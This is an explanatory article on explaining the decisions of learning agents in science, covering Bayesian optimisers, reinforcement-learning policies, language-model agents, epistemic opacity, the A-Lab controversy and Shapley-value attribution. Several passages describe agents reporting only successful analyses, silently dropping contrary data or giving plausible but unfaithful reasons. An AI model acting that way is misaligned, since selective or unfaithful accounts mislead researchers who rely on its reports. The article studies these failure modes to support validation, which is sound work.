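# Explaining the Individual Decisions of Learning Agents in Scientific Discovery

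## What does a learning agent decide in research, and what counts as explaining it?

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions in sequence using a model or a rule learned from data. In research, such agents now choose which compound to test next, where on a sample to aim an X-ray beam, which measurements to leave out of an analysis and when to stop. Each decision is one choice among the options available at one point in a study. To explain a decision is to say why the agent made that choice rather than another. People who ask "why this experiment?" can want different things, so an answer that satisfies one person may be useless to another.

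Many of these decisions take place in self-driving laboratories, where an algorithm uses earlier results to choose each experiment and automated instruments carry it out. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes a cycle in which the system represents current knowledge, selects an experiment, translates it into a protocol that machines can execute, runs it, analyses the data, updates its model and starts again. At the level of autonomy that King calls "closed-loop", humans specify the objective, the available actions and the operating boundaries, and the system chooses within them. So part of the explanation for any given experiment usually lies in the choices of the people who set the system up.

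### The parts of a decision

Any agent's decision has four parts: the history *h* of everything the agent has observed and done so far, the set of options, the objective that determines which options are better, and the choice *a*. The agent's policy, π, is the rule that maps its history to its next action, so *a* = π(*h*). Some policies give only a probability for each option, π(*a*|*h*), and then draw one, so chance is part of the explanation.

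Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, point out that improving a property, mapping a response and telling two hypotheses apart call for different rules for selecting experiments. Given the same history and options, an agent looking for the highest yield and an agent trying to separate two reaction mechanisms could properly choose different experiments. Xu and colleagues also distinguish the conditions an agent commands from those the apparatus produces and those the instruments observe. A decision is only the command, so an explanation of it won't account for a pump that then delivers half the volume.

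### Three kinds of agent

A Bayesian optimiser has two working pieces. The surrogate model is a cheap statistical model of an expensive experiment, often a Gaussian process, and for any untried condition *x* it gives a predicted outcome μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). The acquisition function turns those two numbers into a score, and the optimiser proposes the condition that scores highest. One common choice is the upper confidence bound:

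score(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*)

Here κ sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose spot A, close to some good readings, has a predicted value of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while spot B, in an unvisited area, has a predicted value of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.30. With κ = 1, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.80, so the optimiser measures A. With κ = 2, A scores 0.90 and B scores 1.10, so it measures B. Measuring where the prediction is already high is called exploitation, and measuring where the uncertainty is high is called exploration.

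*A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025) describes agents of this kind choosing where to measure a wafer. They ran at beamlines, experimental stations that use X-rays from a ring-shaped particle accelerator called a synchrotron. The agents calculated a "scientific value" from the positions already measured and from labels that grouped similar data, fitted a Gaussian process to it, and used the upper confidence bound to pick the next location. During the experiment, the team discovered that the agents were exploiting too heavily. Measurements were crowded near the wafer's edge, and large regions were thinly sampled.

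Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Training aims to maximize the cumulative reward. The action value Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy, and some agents simply take the action with the highest Q. For all but small problems, a neural network approximates the policy, the action values or both. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural-network policy, trained in a simulator, to control a real tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnets. The network took in magnetic measurements and put out coil voltages, and the reward in training depended on how closely the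 plasma kept to a target shape and position.

A Bayesian optimiser calculates its score afresh for every candidate, so it uses its objective each time it chooses. A trained policy's reward shaped the network earlier, during training, and when the network sets a voltage it only turns readings into numbers. Saying that it acted "to keep the plasma in shape" therefore describes its training, and is perhaps a good guess about its behaviour, but does not describe a step in the calculation.

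A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and acts again. The software around the model, called the scaffold, formats the prompts, routes the tool calls, adds each result to the history and stops the loop when some criterion is met. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the agent's policy as having one component from the base model, which governs the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word), and another from the scaffold. The trace is the full record of messages, tool calls and observations during a run.

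In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) describe running a team of such agents at a beamline of the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York State, for more than 50 active hours over three sessions. The samples were films of nanoparticles packed into ordered lattices, and the task was to map how the packing varied from place to place. One agent operated the instrument, another analysed the scattering patterns, and a third steered the measurements by setting up a Gaussian process. The language models interpreted the scientist's aims, while established scientific software did the calculations. In one session the team switched the acquisition function from expected improvement, which favours points likely to beat the best result so far, to an upper confidence bound tuned towards exploitation. The choice to measure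 a particular spot can therefore be explained by the Gaussian process, and also by the conversation in which the team decided how to use it.

| | History | Options | Objective | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimiser | Conditions tried and their results | Untried conditions | Acquisition function, computed at each step | Highest-scoring condition |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | Current state or recent observations | Permitted actions, such as coil voltages | Reward, applied during training | Output of the trained policy |
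| Language-model agent | Prompts, messages and tool results | Tool calls and text that the scaffold accepts | The request, as the trained model interprets it | Generated text, which the scaffold may execute |

### Five answers to "why this experiment?"

Take one of those measurements near the edge of the wafer, and suppose a colleague asks why the agent made it.

One answer explains the measurement by the objective it served. The acquisition function put a lot of weight on high predicted value, and the prediction was high there. The beamline team needed this answer because it showed them what to change. It is useful for checking that a campaign pursued the intended question, or for retuning it for the next run, but it doesn't show whether the high prediction was reliable.

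For that, the colleague has to ask which inputs mattered. Two earlier readings may have raised the score, and the beam may have been misaligned for both. Attribution methods divide a score among the things that contributed to it (Shapley values are the best-known rule for the division). Counterfactual explanations look for the part of the input that would have to change for the choice to change. Answers about inputs are the ones to use for finding artefacts, faulty sensors and irrelevant cues. Saulières reports that counterfactual methods remain under-represented in work on reinforcement learning, which is a pity, since experimenters naturally ask what would have changed an agent's choice.

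An explanation can also cover the training experience behind a choice. For the wafer, this experience hardly differs from the inputs, because the earlier measurements are also the data to which the agents fitted the Gaussian process. In a reinforcement-learning policy, the inputs are the current readings, while the training experience is a separate, long run of earlier episodes, often simulated. Some explanation methods identify the past experiences that led to a behaviour. These methods help people judge whether the agent is working under conditions it has met before and decide what to train it on next. With a language model, the relevant experience may be a few documents among an enormous number, and people outside the company that trained the model often cannot inspect them.

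An explanation can also describe the internal computation, the operations that turned the history into the choice. For an upper confidence bound, this is a short piece of algebra applied to the surrogate model's predicted mean and uncertainty, and a colleague could redo it. Anyone with the weights could also repeat a large neural network's arithmetic, but that would explain very little. Researchers have to find out which internal signals determine the choice and what those signals represent. This takes a lot of work, but the answer could help predict how the agent will behave in untested situations and show whether a reason the agent stated played any part in its choice.

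Finally, the colleague may want the recorded reasons and approvals. Luthra and colleagues argue for "decision-level provenance", a record of who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected an experimental action, with links to the supporting evidence, and they built an audit of their beamline sessions around it. King similarly argues that every scientific claim should carry a machine-readable record that includes the experiments selected and the reasons for selecting them. A reviewer, a replicating laboratory or an investigator of a damaged sample would ask for this kind of record first. A less detailed version is already in use. *Lightfall* (2026), which presents a control platform for synchrotron beamlines, describes a session in May 2026 in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, launched an autonomous scan on real hardware from one plain-language request. The software wrote the full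 record of tool calls to the beamline's logbook, so others can reconstruct the scan from the record alone, but they cannot tell from it why the model called those tools with those settings.

All five answers can be true of the same measurement, but accepting one in place of another causes problems. A signed approval is not evidence that the edge readings were sound, and a perfect account of the algebra does not show who decided that κ should be small.

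### Faithful, plausible and readable explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it gives the actual cause of a decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. It can easily be one without the other. Suppose an agent reports that it measured a spot because the spot lies on a boundary between two crystal phases. A materials scientist would find that sensible. But if the agent chose the spot because its surrogate model was uncertain there, and the boundary made no difference to the score, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Conversely, a list of ten thousand weighted inputs might be perfectly faithful and convince nobody. Asking scientists whether they like an explanation measures only plausibility. Measuring faithfulness requires an intervention, such as removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the choice changes.

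Explanations also differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they cover. A local explanation accounts for one choice of action, such as "it measured here because of these two readings", while a global explanation describes the whole policy, such as "it goes to the edges before the centre". A global explanation can be right on most occasions but wrong about the measurement in dispute, so a researcher defending one data point needs a local one. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a week of instrument time would probably prefer a global explanation.

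There are two broad ways to obtain either kind. A post hoc explanation comes after the decision, from a method separate from the one that decided. A readable model needs no separate method, because its policy is already in a form that people can follow, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. Saulières distinguishes policies that are readable from the start from readable imitations that researchers fit to an opaque policy. (The literature also calls these imitations "surrogates", a term easily confused with the surrogate model of an experiment.) An imitation may disagree with the original in exactly the cases that matter, so it needs the same evidence of faithfulness as any other post hoc explanation. A readable policy largely avoids this doubt because the explanation is the decision rule itself. Its rules may still be too long to read, however, or use terms that mean nothing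 to a scientist.

### DENDRAL, Adam and Eve

Artificial intelligence in science began with programs whose reasoning people could follow. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, the patterns of fragment masses that an instrument records when it breaks a molecule apart. In *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) describe its problem as finding the most plausible hypothesis about an organic molecule's structure, given its mass spectrum. The program generated candidate structures, predicted a spectrum for each, threw out those that disagreed with the data and ranked the rest. Chemists had supplied many of the rules, and a chemist could inspect every step. DENDRAL interpreted spectra that people gave it, but it did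 not choose experiments.

Adam, a robotic system for yeast genetics, did choose them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how it searched for the genes behind enzymes that biologists knew existed in yeast but could not match to a gene. Each hypothesis was a logical statement, for instance that gene YBR166C encodes the enzyme with the class number 1.1.1.25. Adam combined that statement with a logical model of yeast metabolism to derive a prediction that adding a particular compound should affect the growth of a strain that lacks the gene. It then designed an experiment to compare that strain with normal yeast, with and without the compound. Anyone could trace the choice of compound for a given well back through the derivation to the hypothesis. The formal record of the investigation was a tree ten levels deep with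 more than 10,000 elements. Adam's analysis of the growth data was less transparent because it used random forests, a statistical learning method.

Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. It also got one wrong. Adam concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes an enzyme called a glutaminase, and its growth experiments supported this. But the gene is also known to encode part of a protein kinase, a regulator of metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam's model of metabolism had no kinases in it. Sparkes and colleagues allow that the gene may do both jobs. The reasons Adam displayed were the reasons it had acted on, so its explanation was faithful, but a faithful explanation can still lead to a false conclusion about nature. Because the reasoning was explicit, people could see which piece of knowledge was missing.

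Eve, Adam's successor, screened compounds for new drugs, and the reasons for its experiments were different in kind from Adam's. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) explain in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* that Eve began by testing a random subset of its library, so those compounds were chosen by chance. After confirming the hits, it fitted a linear model that predicts a compound's activity from its structural features. The model is mathematically equivalent to a simple Gaussian process, so it also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Eve then picked batches of 64 compounds by combining high predicted activity with high uncertainty, which effectively makes it an early Bayesian optimiser. Its formula could be inspected, but it produced a score, whereas Adam's logic had produced an argument about genes and enzymes. King regards Eve as the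 ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, which can likewise search very efficiently without ever stating a scientific hypothesis.

Language-model agents are even further from DENDRAL's openness. According to Ríos-García and colleagues, these agents' behaviour comes from statistical regularities learned in training, and how they reach scientific conclusions is largely closed to scrutiny. They write far more about their reasons than Eve ever recorded, but this writing relates to their decisions less directly than DENDRAL's rules, which did the inferring. A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes as its reasoning before it answers or acts, comes from the same network as the action. That text feeds into what the model produces next, so it may well influence the choice. Researchers have to test how much by changing the inputs and checking whether the stated reasons change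 accordingly.

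## Why do unexplained decisions make results harder to validate?

People disagree about whether an agent's opacity matters to science at all, and each side is right about some results. Some argue that a result should be judged by the evidence for it, so anyone can test a new catalyst or check a new proof without knowing how the agent found it. Others argue that the agent has already shaped that evidence by picking the experiments, cleaning the data and deciding when it had seen enough. Which side is right about a particular result depends mostly on whether the result's credibility is affected by how long and how selectively the agent searched for it.

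### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave epistemic opacity its usual definition in a 2009 paper on computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every step that bears on whether the result is justified. A simulation may therefore be opaque to the physicist who runs it but fairly clear to the programmer who wrote it. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque if people, given their nature, could never know all the relevant steps. Many simulations are essentially opaque because they take more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime, and large neural networks plausibly are too.

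Humphreys's definition of opacity would make nearly all of science opaque if it covered every step behind a result. He can answer that it covers only the steps that matter to justification, which seems right. A chemist doesn't know every operation in her spectrometer's software, and she knows even less about what her brain does when she has a hunch, but nobody rejects her results for that reason. She can use the theory of the spectrometer and calibration on known samples to work out which steps she can safely ignore. Nobody has a comparable theory for a trained network. But if only some steps matter, we learn little from calling an agent opaque until someone says which of its steps the result depends on.

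### Discovery and justification

One way to identify which steps matter is to separate the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they test them. In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi recalls the chemist August Kekulé, who said that he got the idea of a ring-shaped benzene molecule from a dream about a snake with its tail in its mouth. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring structure.

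In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede argues that opacity is often harmless, because scientists who use a network's output to decide what to look at, and then justify their finding by other means, don't need to know how the network worked. In knot theory, for example, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others, and its success suggested that the properties were related. They worked out which inputs mattered most, guessed at a formula and found counterexamples to it. They then proved a revised version, in a proof that does not mention the network.

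The case of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, is similar. His team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance but had not published the answer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that when he described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's research agent, it returned five hypotheses within two days and ranked his team's first. The laboratory work supports that hypothesis regardless of how Co-Scientist arrived at it.

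Mizrahi argues that scientists may use opaque systems for discovery but should not use them to justify claims. Other researchers must be able to examine the methods that support a claim, and they cannot do so when the only support is an opaque system's output.

The rule is hard to apply to learning agents because they explore and produce evidence at the same time. When an agent at a beamline chooses where to measure a sample, it is looking for something interesting and also producing the data that will later support a conclusion. A defender of the rule can reply that researchers should separate the two jobs. They should let the agent explore freely, write down the claim it arrives at, and test that claim on fresh data under a plan they fixed beforehand. The agent's choices would then affect only which claim gets tested.

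That reply works where a second round is practical, but in materials science it often isn't. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that an attempt to synthesise a material can take months, and that somebody still has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence. A quantum-mechanical calculation of the material's stability takes hours, but it gives only a proxy. Google DeepMind similarly says that agents make hypotheses easy to produce, while physical tests remain slow and expensive. The measurements an agent made while exploring will therefore often be the only ones available.

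### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust the results of a computational process if it reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can follow its steps. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: the methods engineers use to verify and validate software, checks that a result holds when the model's assumptions change, the history of successes and failures with similar systems, and expert knowledge.

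Mizrahi and reliabilists would disagree about AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Mizrahi treats it as a black box whose output is no part of a justification. A reliabilist would point out that biologists can compare its predictions with structures that other people have measured, and that it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. Google DeepMind cites these scores as one reason researchers value AlphaFold. The reliabilist's position is stronger here, because a high-confidence prediction from a system with a long record is some evidence about a protein, much as a reading from a well-tested instrument is.

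When a program's decisions are unexplained, it is harder to tell which track record is relevant to a new use. Suppose a program identifies common oxides correctly 95% of the time, and a laboratory then uses it on compounds that nobody has ever made. The 95% may be irrelevant there, and discovery requires using systems on cases where they have no record. A reliabilist, who judges a method by its track record, can ask for results on cases that resemble the new use, including plenty in which the correct answer is that there is nothing new. This helps, but someone must still judge which cases are similar, and that is difficult without knowing what the program responds to. A partial explanation can help by showing some of the features it relies on.

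Anyone with access to an agent can give it a hundred datasets of pure noise and count how often it reports an effect, which would be harder to do with a human scientist. This measures the false-positive rate of the agent's whole chain of choices without explaining any of them. The test works only if the same model and scaffold are still available and simulated data are a fair substitute for real data.

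### Machine-checked proofs

Checking the product works best in mathematics. Lean is a formal language in which a mathematician or an agent can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can verify every step. A proof assistant like Lean accepts the proof or returns a detailed error, within seconds according to Bisht and colleagues. The theorem would be just as true if the agent that wrote the proof were completely opaque, or had found the key step by luck or after a million failures.

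Failed attempts affect how much a result can be trusted in most of experimental science, but not in mathematics. A statistical effect that turns up on the millionth attempt is almost certainly noise, whereas a proof that works on the millionth attempt is as good as one that works on the first, because each step follows from the one before. The decisions made during the search for a formal proof are therefore irrelevant to the truth of the result, and no one needs an explanation of them to believe it.

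Even so, a mathematician must read the definitions and the formal statement to check that it is the theorem people care about, although she can skip the proof. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, for instance, the theorem applies to nothing, and Lean will accept the proof anyway. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) sets out what each kind of evidence entitles people to claim. On its account, a proof checker supports the claim that a candidate meets the stated formal constraints, but does not by itself support any broad claim about the empirical world.

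In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, only some of which came with Lean proofs. For those, a reader can run the checker, study the statement of the theorem and largely ignore how the model got there. The others need referees. A long argument in ordinary mathematical prose can have an easily missed gap in a line that begins "clearly". An explanation of why the author expected a step to work would save time by helping a referee decide where to look hardest, but the referee would still have to check the step. Google DeepMind's Thang Luong, who led the work on a proof-writing agent called Aletheia, fears "proof indigestion", in which AI systems produce results faster than people can review them. Aletheia uses a second component to check proofs written in natural language, which should reduce errors but cannot provide the guarantee that Lean does.

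A proof checker also can't establish how good the model is at mathematics. Even if all 722 manuscripts in the release are correct, readers still need to know how many problems the model attempted and how people chose which manuscripts to publish. Unlike the correctness of a theorem, the model's success rate depends on its failed attempts.

### Decisions that a check of the product misses

Most scientific claims resemble the success rate more than the theorem. Take an agent that looks for an effect in data that are pure noise. It runs a test at the 5% level, so it has a 5% chance of finding an "effect" and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If it tries 10 independent analyses, the chance that all 10 correctly find nothing is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one false effect is therefore

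1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

An agent that reports only the successful analysis will have something to report about 40% of the time. A reviewer who reruns that analysis on the same data will get exactly the same number. The code is correct, the data are real and the result reproduces, but it is still noise. (Real analyses of one dataset usually overlap, which makes the figure lower than 40%, though still well above 5%.)

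The effect on a field depends on how many of its ideas are true. Suppose agents test 100 ideas, of which 10 are true, and a single analysis detects a true effect 80% of the time. With one analysis per idea, they announce 8 true effects and between 4 and 5 false ones, so roughly a third of them are wrong. With 10 independent analyses per idea, they find practically all 10 true effects but also announce about 36 false ones, so nearly four in five announcements are wrong.

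In this example, the reviewer can correct the problem if she knows how many analyses there were, even if she doesn't know why the agent chose them. If there were 10, she can require each to pass at the 0.5% level, which brings the overall chance of a false effect back to just under 5%. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository for registering all AI-generated hypotheses in advance, which would make it much harder to lose track of the number of analyses.

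Counting the analyses an agent ran is not always enough, however. An agent may run one analysis and report it honestly, yet still be likely to mislead because it would have run a different one if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. In the notation for an agent's policy, *a* = π(*h*), the log shows one history *h* and the choice *a* that followed from it, but the true error rate depends on what π would have done with the other histories chance could have produced. To learn that, a reviewer needs either an explanation of the policy or many reruns of the agent on other data. Experiments are also needed to determine whether auditors can spot selection from the logs alone.

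Dropped data raise the same problem. An agent may exclude a reading because the detector failed or because the reading contradicted its hypothesis, and the cleaned dataset looks identical either way. It helps to know whether the agent would have kept the reading if it had supported the hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues fear that current systems discard discrepant measurements as noise when they should reconsider the mechanism they have assumed. They give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers thought impossible, and who received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 29 years later. They argue that a statistical model trained on the literature of the time would probably have thrown out his observation.

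The choice of metric can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. If 95 of 100 samples are free of a defect, a classifier that labels every sample defect-free is 95% accurate but never finds the defect. If an agent tried several metrics and reported only accuracy, the reported figure would still be correct. A reader who knows the subject can catch this problem without an explanation of the agent's choice, provided the report includes how common the defect is.

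An agent's choice of experiments can also bias its results. The synchrotron measurements clustered near the wafer's edge, so even if each one was accurate, a plain average of them would describe the edge better than the whole wafer. Reporting only the best result creates a related bias. Suppose 10 catalysts all have a true yield of 70%, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the 10 readings will be about 73% on average, so an agent that reports its best catalyst will tend to overstate the yield by about 3 points. Measuring that catalyst again removes the bias, even if the agent never explains its choice.

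The decision to stop collecting data matters too. If an agent checks for an effect after each new batch and stops as soon as the test passes, each check is another opportunity for noise to produce a false positive. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that 10 equally spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 19%. The final dataset looks like one whose size was planned in advance, unless someone recorded the stopping rule.

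### The A-Lab case

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, shows how several of these decisions can combine in a physical experiment. Its robots mix and heat ingredients, then measure the product by powder X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the arrangement of their atoms, so each material gives a pattern of peaks. An algorithm analyzes the pattern and decides whether the synthesis has succeeded. If not, the system changes the recipe and tries again. Interpreting the pattern is therefore also a stopping decision, since a mistaken "success" ends the search for that target.

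Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, or 43 with some human intervention. In March 2024, the chemists Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the claim in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials was new. *Nature* later published a correction to the A-Lab paper. The counts here come from Leeman and colleagues and describe the original claims.

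Most of the dispute is about whether the atoms in A-Lab's materials are ordered. A crystal is disordered when different elements occupy the same set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions. A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures that contains no disordered compounds. A-Lab counted a target as new if the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of known materials, did not list it. Many targets were ordered versions of known disordered materials. To claim one of these as new, a laboratory has to show that the atoms in its sample are ordered.

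A-Lab's reading of the patterns relied on Rietveld refinement, in which software starts from a proposed structure, calculates the pattern it should give, and adjusts the structure until the calculated and measured patterns agree as well as possible. A good fit does not guarantee the right structure, because different structures can give the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues therefore say that chemists must also try to explain the pattern with known materials, and claim a new one only if the known ones do worse. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 claimed materials as full successes and 7 as partial ones, in which the target made up less than half of the product by weight. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36. (They add that even the threshold of 50% purity for a full success was unusually low for the field.)

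| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit too poor to support a conclusion | 18 | Inspection of the fit, especially the peaks it missed |
| Structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 | A record of the substitution |
| No evidence that the atoms are in the predicted order | 24 | A comparison with the known disordered structure and, for some compounds, another kind of measurement |
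| Compound already in the database | 3 | A database search |

Some compounds had several problems, so the counts add up to more than 36. Mg₃NiO₄ had two. The predicted ordered structure should produce a peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has no peak there, and the A-Lab team had fitted a disordered structure instead. The compound's atomic spacing is also about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected for an ordinary three-to-one mixture of the two, and chemists have studied such mixtures for years.

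Leeman and colleagues found these problems in the published patterns without any account of the algorithm's internal workings, which in one respect supports the view that checking the product is enough. But the check required specialists to go through the compounds one at a time. They also had to recover the measurements by digitising the published plots and adding the fitted curve to the leftover error. They acknowledge that this gave them poorer data than the originals and do not claim their own fits are definitive.

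Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the group behind A-Lab, had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted more data that he argued confirmed the syntheses, and wrote that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He said his aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, which is reasonable but supports a smaller claim than the one in the paper. Under Li's account of evidence, researchers can claim that a self-driving laboratory made its targets under stated criteria, but they cannot infer from this alone that the materials are new. Even the smaller claim looks doubtful for many of the 36 successes, because 18 of them had very poor fits.

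An explanation of each verdict could have exposed much of this before publication. If the software had listed the structures it compared with each pattern, a chemist could have seen at once whether the known disordered version was among them. For Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, asking why the software preferred the ordered structure to the disordered one would have been enough. A peak near 18.4 degrees should be 59% as high as the tallest peak if the atoms are ordered and 33% as high if they are disordered. The ordered model greatly overestimated that peak, so the data already contained the evidence against it.

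For other compounds, no explanation of the software's choice would have helped. The ordered and disordered versions of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ give almost identical patterns because tin and antimony scatter X-rays to nearly the same degree. Even a perfectly faithful account of how the software analyzed the pattern would not have shown where the tin atoms were. The laboratory needed another kind of measurement to determine whether they were ordered.

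## Why did the optimiser propose this experiment?

A Bayesian optimiser scores each candidate experiment with a formula and proposes the one with the best score. Anyone can recompute the scores, so it should be the easiest learning agent to explain, but "it had the best score" rarely tells an experimenter what she wants to know. If the optimiser proposes heating a mixture to 180 °C for six hours, she may ask whether the temperature or the time made the proposal attractive, and whether the optimiser predicts a good result there or simply has no data. Researchers can answer both questions by decomposing the score, sometimes exactly. The answers describe the optimiser's model of the experiment, which can be wrong.

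### How the optimiser scores an experiment

After each experiment, the optimiser refits its surrogate model to all the results so far and rescores the candidates with the acquisition function. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

The usual surrogate, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar results. A function called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades as conditions move apart. Suppose the only reading so far is noise-free and 10 units below average, and the kernel gives it a correlation of 0.8 with a new candidate. The Gaussian process then predicts that the candidate will be 0.8 × 10 = 8 units below average. Its uncertainty about the candidate shrinks to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of what it was before the reading. With more readings, the same calculation uses matrices.

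Once the kernel is fixed, the value of a measurement affects the prediction but not the uncertainty, which depends only on where the optimiser has measured and how noisy the measurements are. So when the optimiser picks a point because the prediction there is uncertain, the positions of the earlier experiments explain the choice, and their results hardly matter.

When the aim is to make something small, such as the level of an impurity, a common score is the confidence bound:

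cb = m − λ·se

This is a lower confidence bound, the counterpart of the upper confidence bound for minimisation. The predicted mean m, the uncertainty se (a standard error) and the weight λ replace μ, σ and κ, and the optimiser proposes the experiment with the lowest cb.

### Dividing the score among the parameters

The formula shows how much of a proposal's score comes from the prediction and how much from the uncertainty, but it treats the recipe as a whole. To find out which parameters were responsible, researchers use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration For Exosuit Personalization*, apply it to the acquisition function, in a method they call ShapleyBO.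 (Other researchers use Shapley values to explain the actions of trained policies.)

In ShapleyBO the players are the parameters of the experiment. A coalition S is any group of them, and its value v(S) is the average score when the parameters in S take their proposed values and the others vary over the search space. With p parameters, the Shapley value of parameter *j* is

φⱼ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

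where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out *j*. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Imagine setting the parameters to their proposed values one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of *j* is the average change in the score when its turn comes, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the parameters in S come before it.

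The contributions always add up to the difference between the proposal's score and the average score. Shapley values are also linear: if a score is a weighted sum of two quantities, each parameter's contribution to the score is the same weighted sum of its contributions to the two quantities. For the confidence bound, this gives

φⱼ(cb) = φⱼ(m) − λφⱼ(se)

ShapleyBO can therefore work out each parameter's contribution to the prediction and to the uncertainty separately, and so tell exploitation from exploration.

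Suppose a chemist wants to reduce an impurity, and an optimiser with λ = 2 proposes a particular temperature and time. The numbers are invented.

| Parameters at their proposed values | Predicted impurity m (%) | Uncertainty se | cb = m − 2·se |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Temperature only | 7 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Time only | 9 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Both | 5 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

Two parameters can go in only two orders. If temperature goes first, it lowers the predicted impurity from 10 to 7, a change of −3. If it goes after time, it lowers the prediction from 9 to 5, a change of −4. Its contribution to the mean is the average, −3.5. It raises the uncertainty by 0.2 in one order and 0.4 in the other, or 0.3 on average, so its contribution to the score is −3.5 − 2(0.3) = −4.1. Time lowers the mean by 1.5 on average and raises the uncertainty by 1.1, so its contribution is −1.5 − 2(1.1)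 = −3.7. The two contributions sum to −7.8, the change in cb from 8 to 0.2.

Temperature and time contribute similar totals, but about 85% of temperature's contribution comes from a good predicted result, while about 60% of time's comes from uncertainty. A chemist who has records of many earlier runs at that reaction time has a good reason to overrule the optimiser, since she already knows most of what it would learn about time. If she distrusts the temperature instead, she should look at the earlier results that made the prediction so low.

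Rodemann and colleagues tested the method on invented functions with known answers. One was a bowl-shaped function of four parameters, θ₁² + 2θ₂² + 3θ₃² + 4θ₄², in which the fourth matters most. Over 30 runs, the average contributions grew from the first parameter to the fourth, as expected. In another test, the noise depended mostly on θ₁ and the result more on θ₂, and the score also penalised noise. On average, θ₁ contributed −87.3 by avoiding noise and −48.5 through the predicted mean. For θ₂, the figures were 0.2 and −157.7. The method can therefore split a parameter's contribution among three reasons as well as two, as long as the score is a sum. Expected improvement is not a plain weighted sum of mean and uncertainty, so ShapleyBO can divide that score among the parameters but can't separate exploration from exploitation as cleanly.

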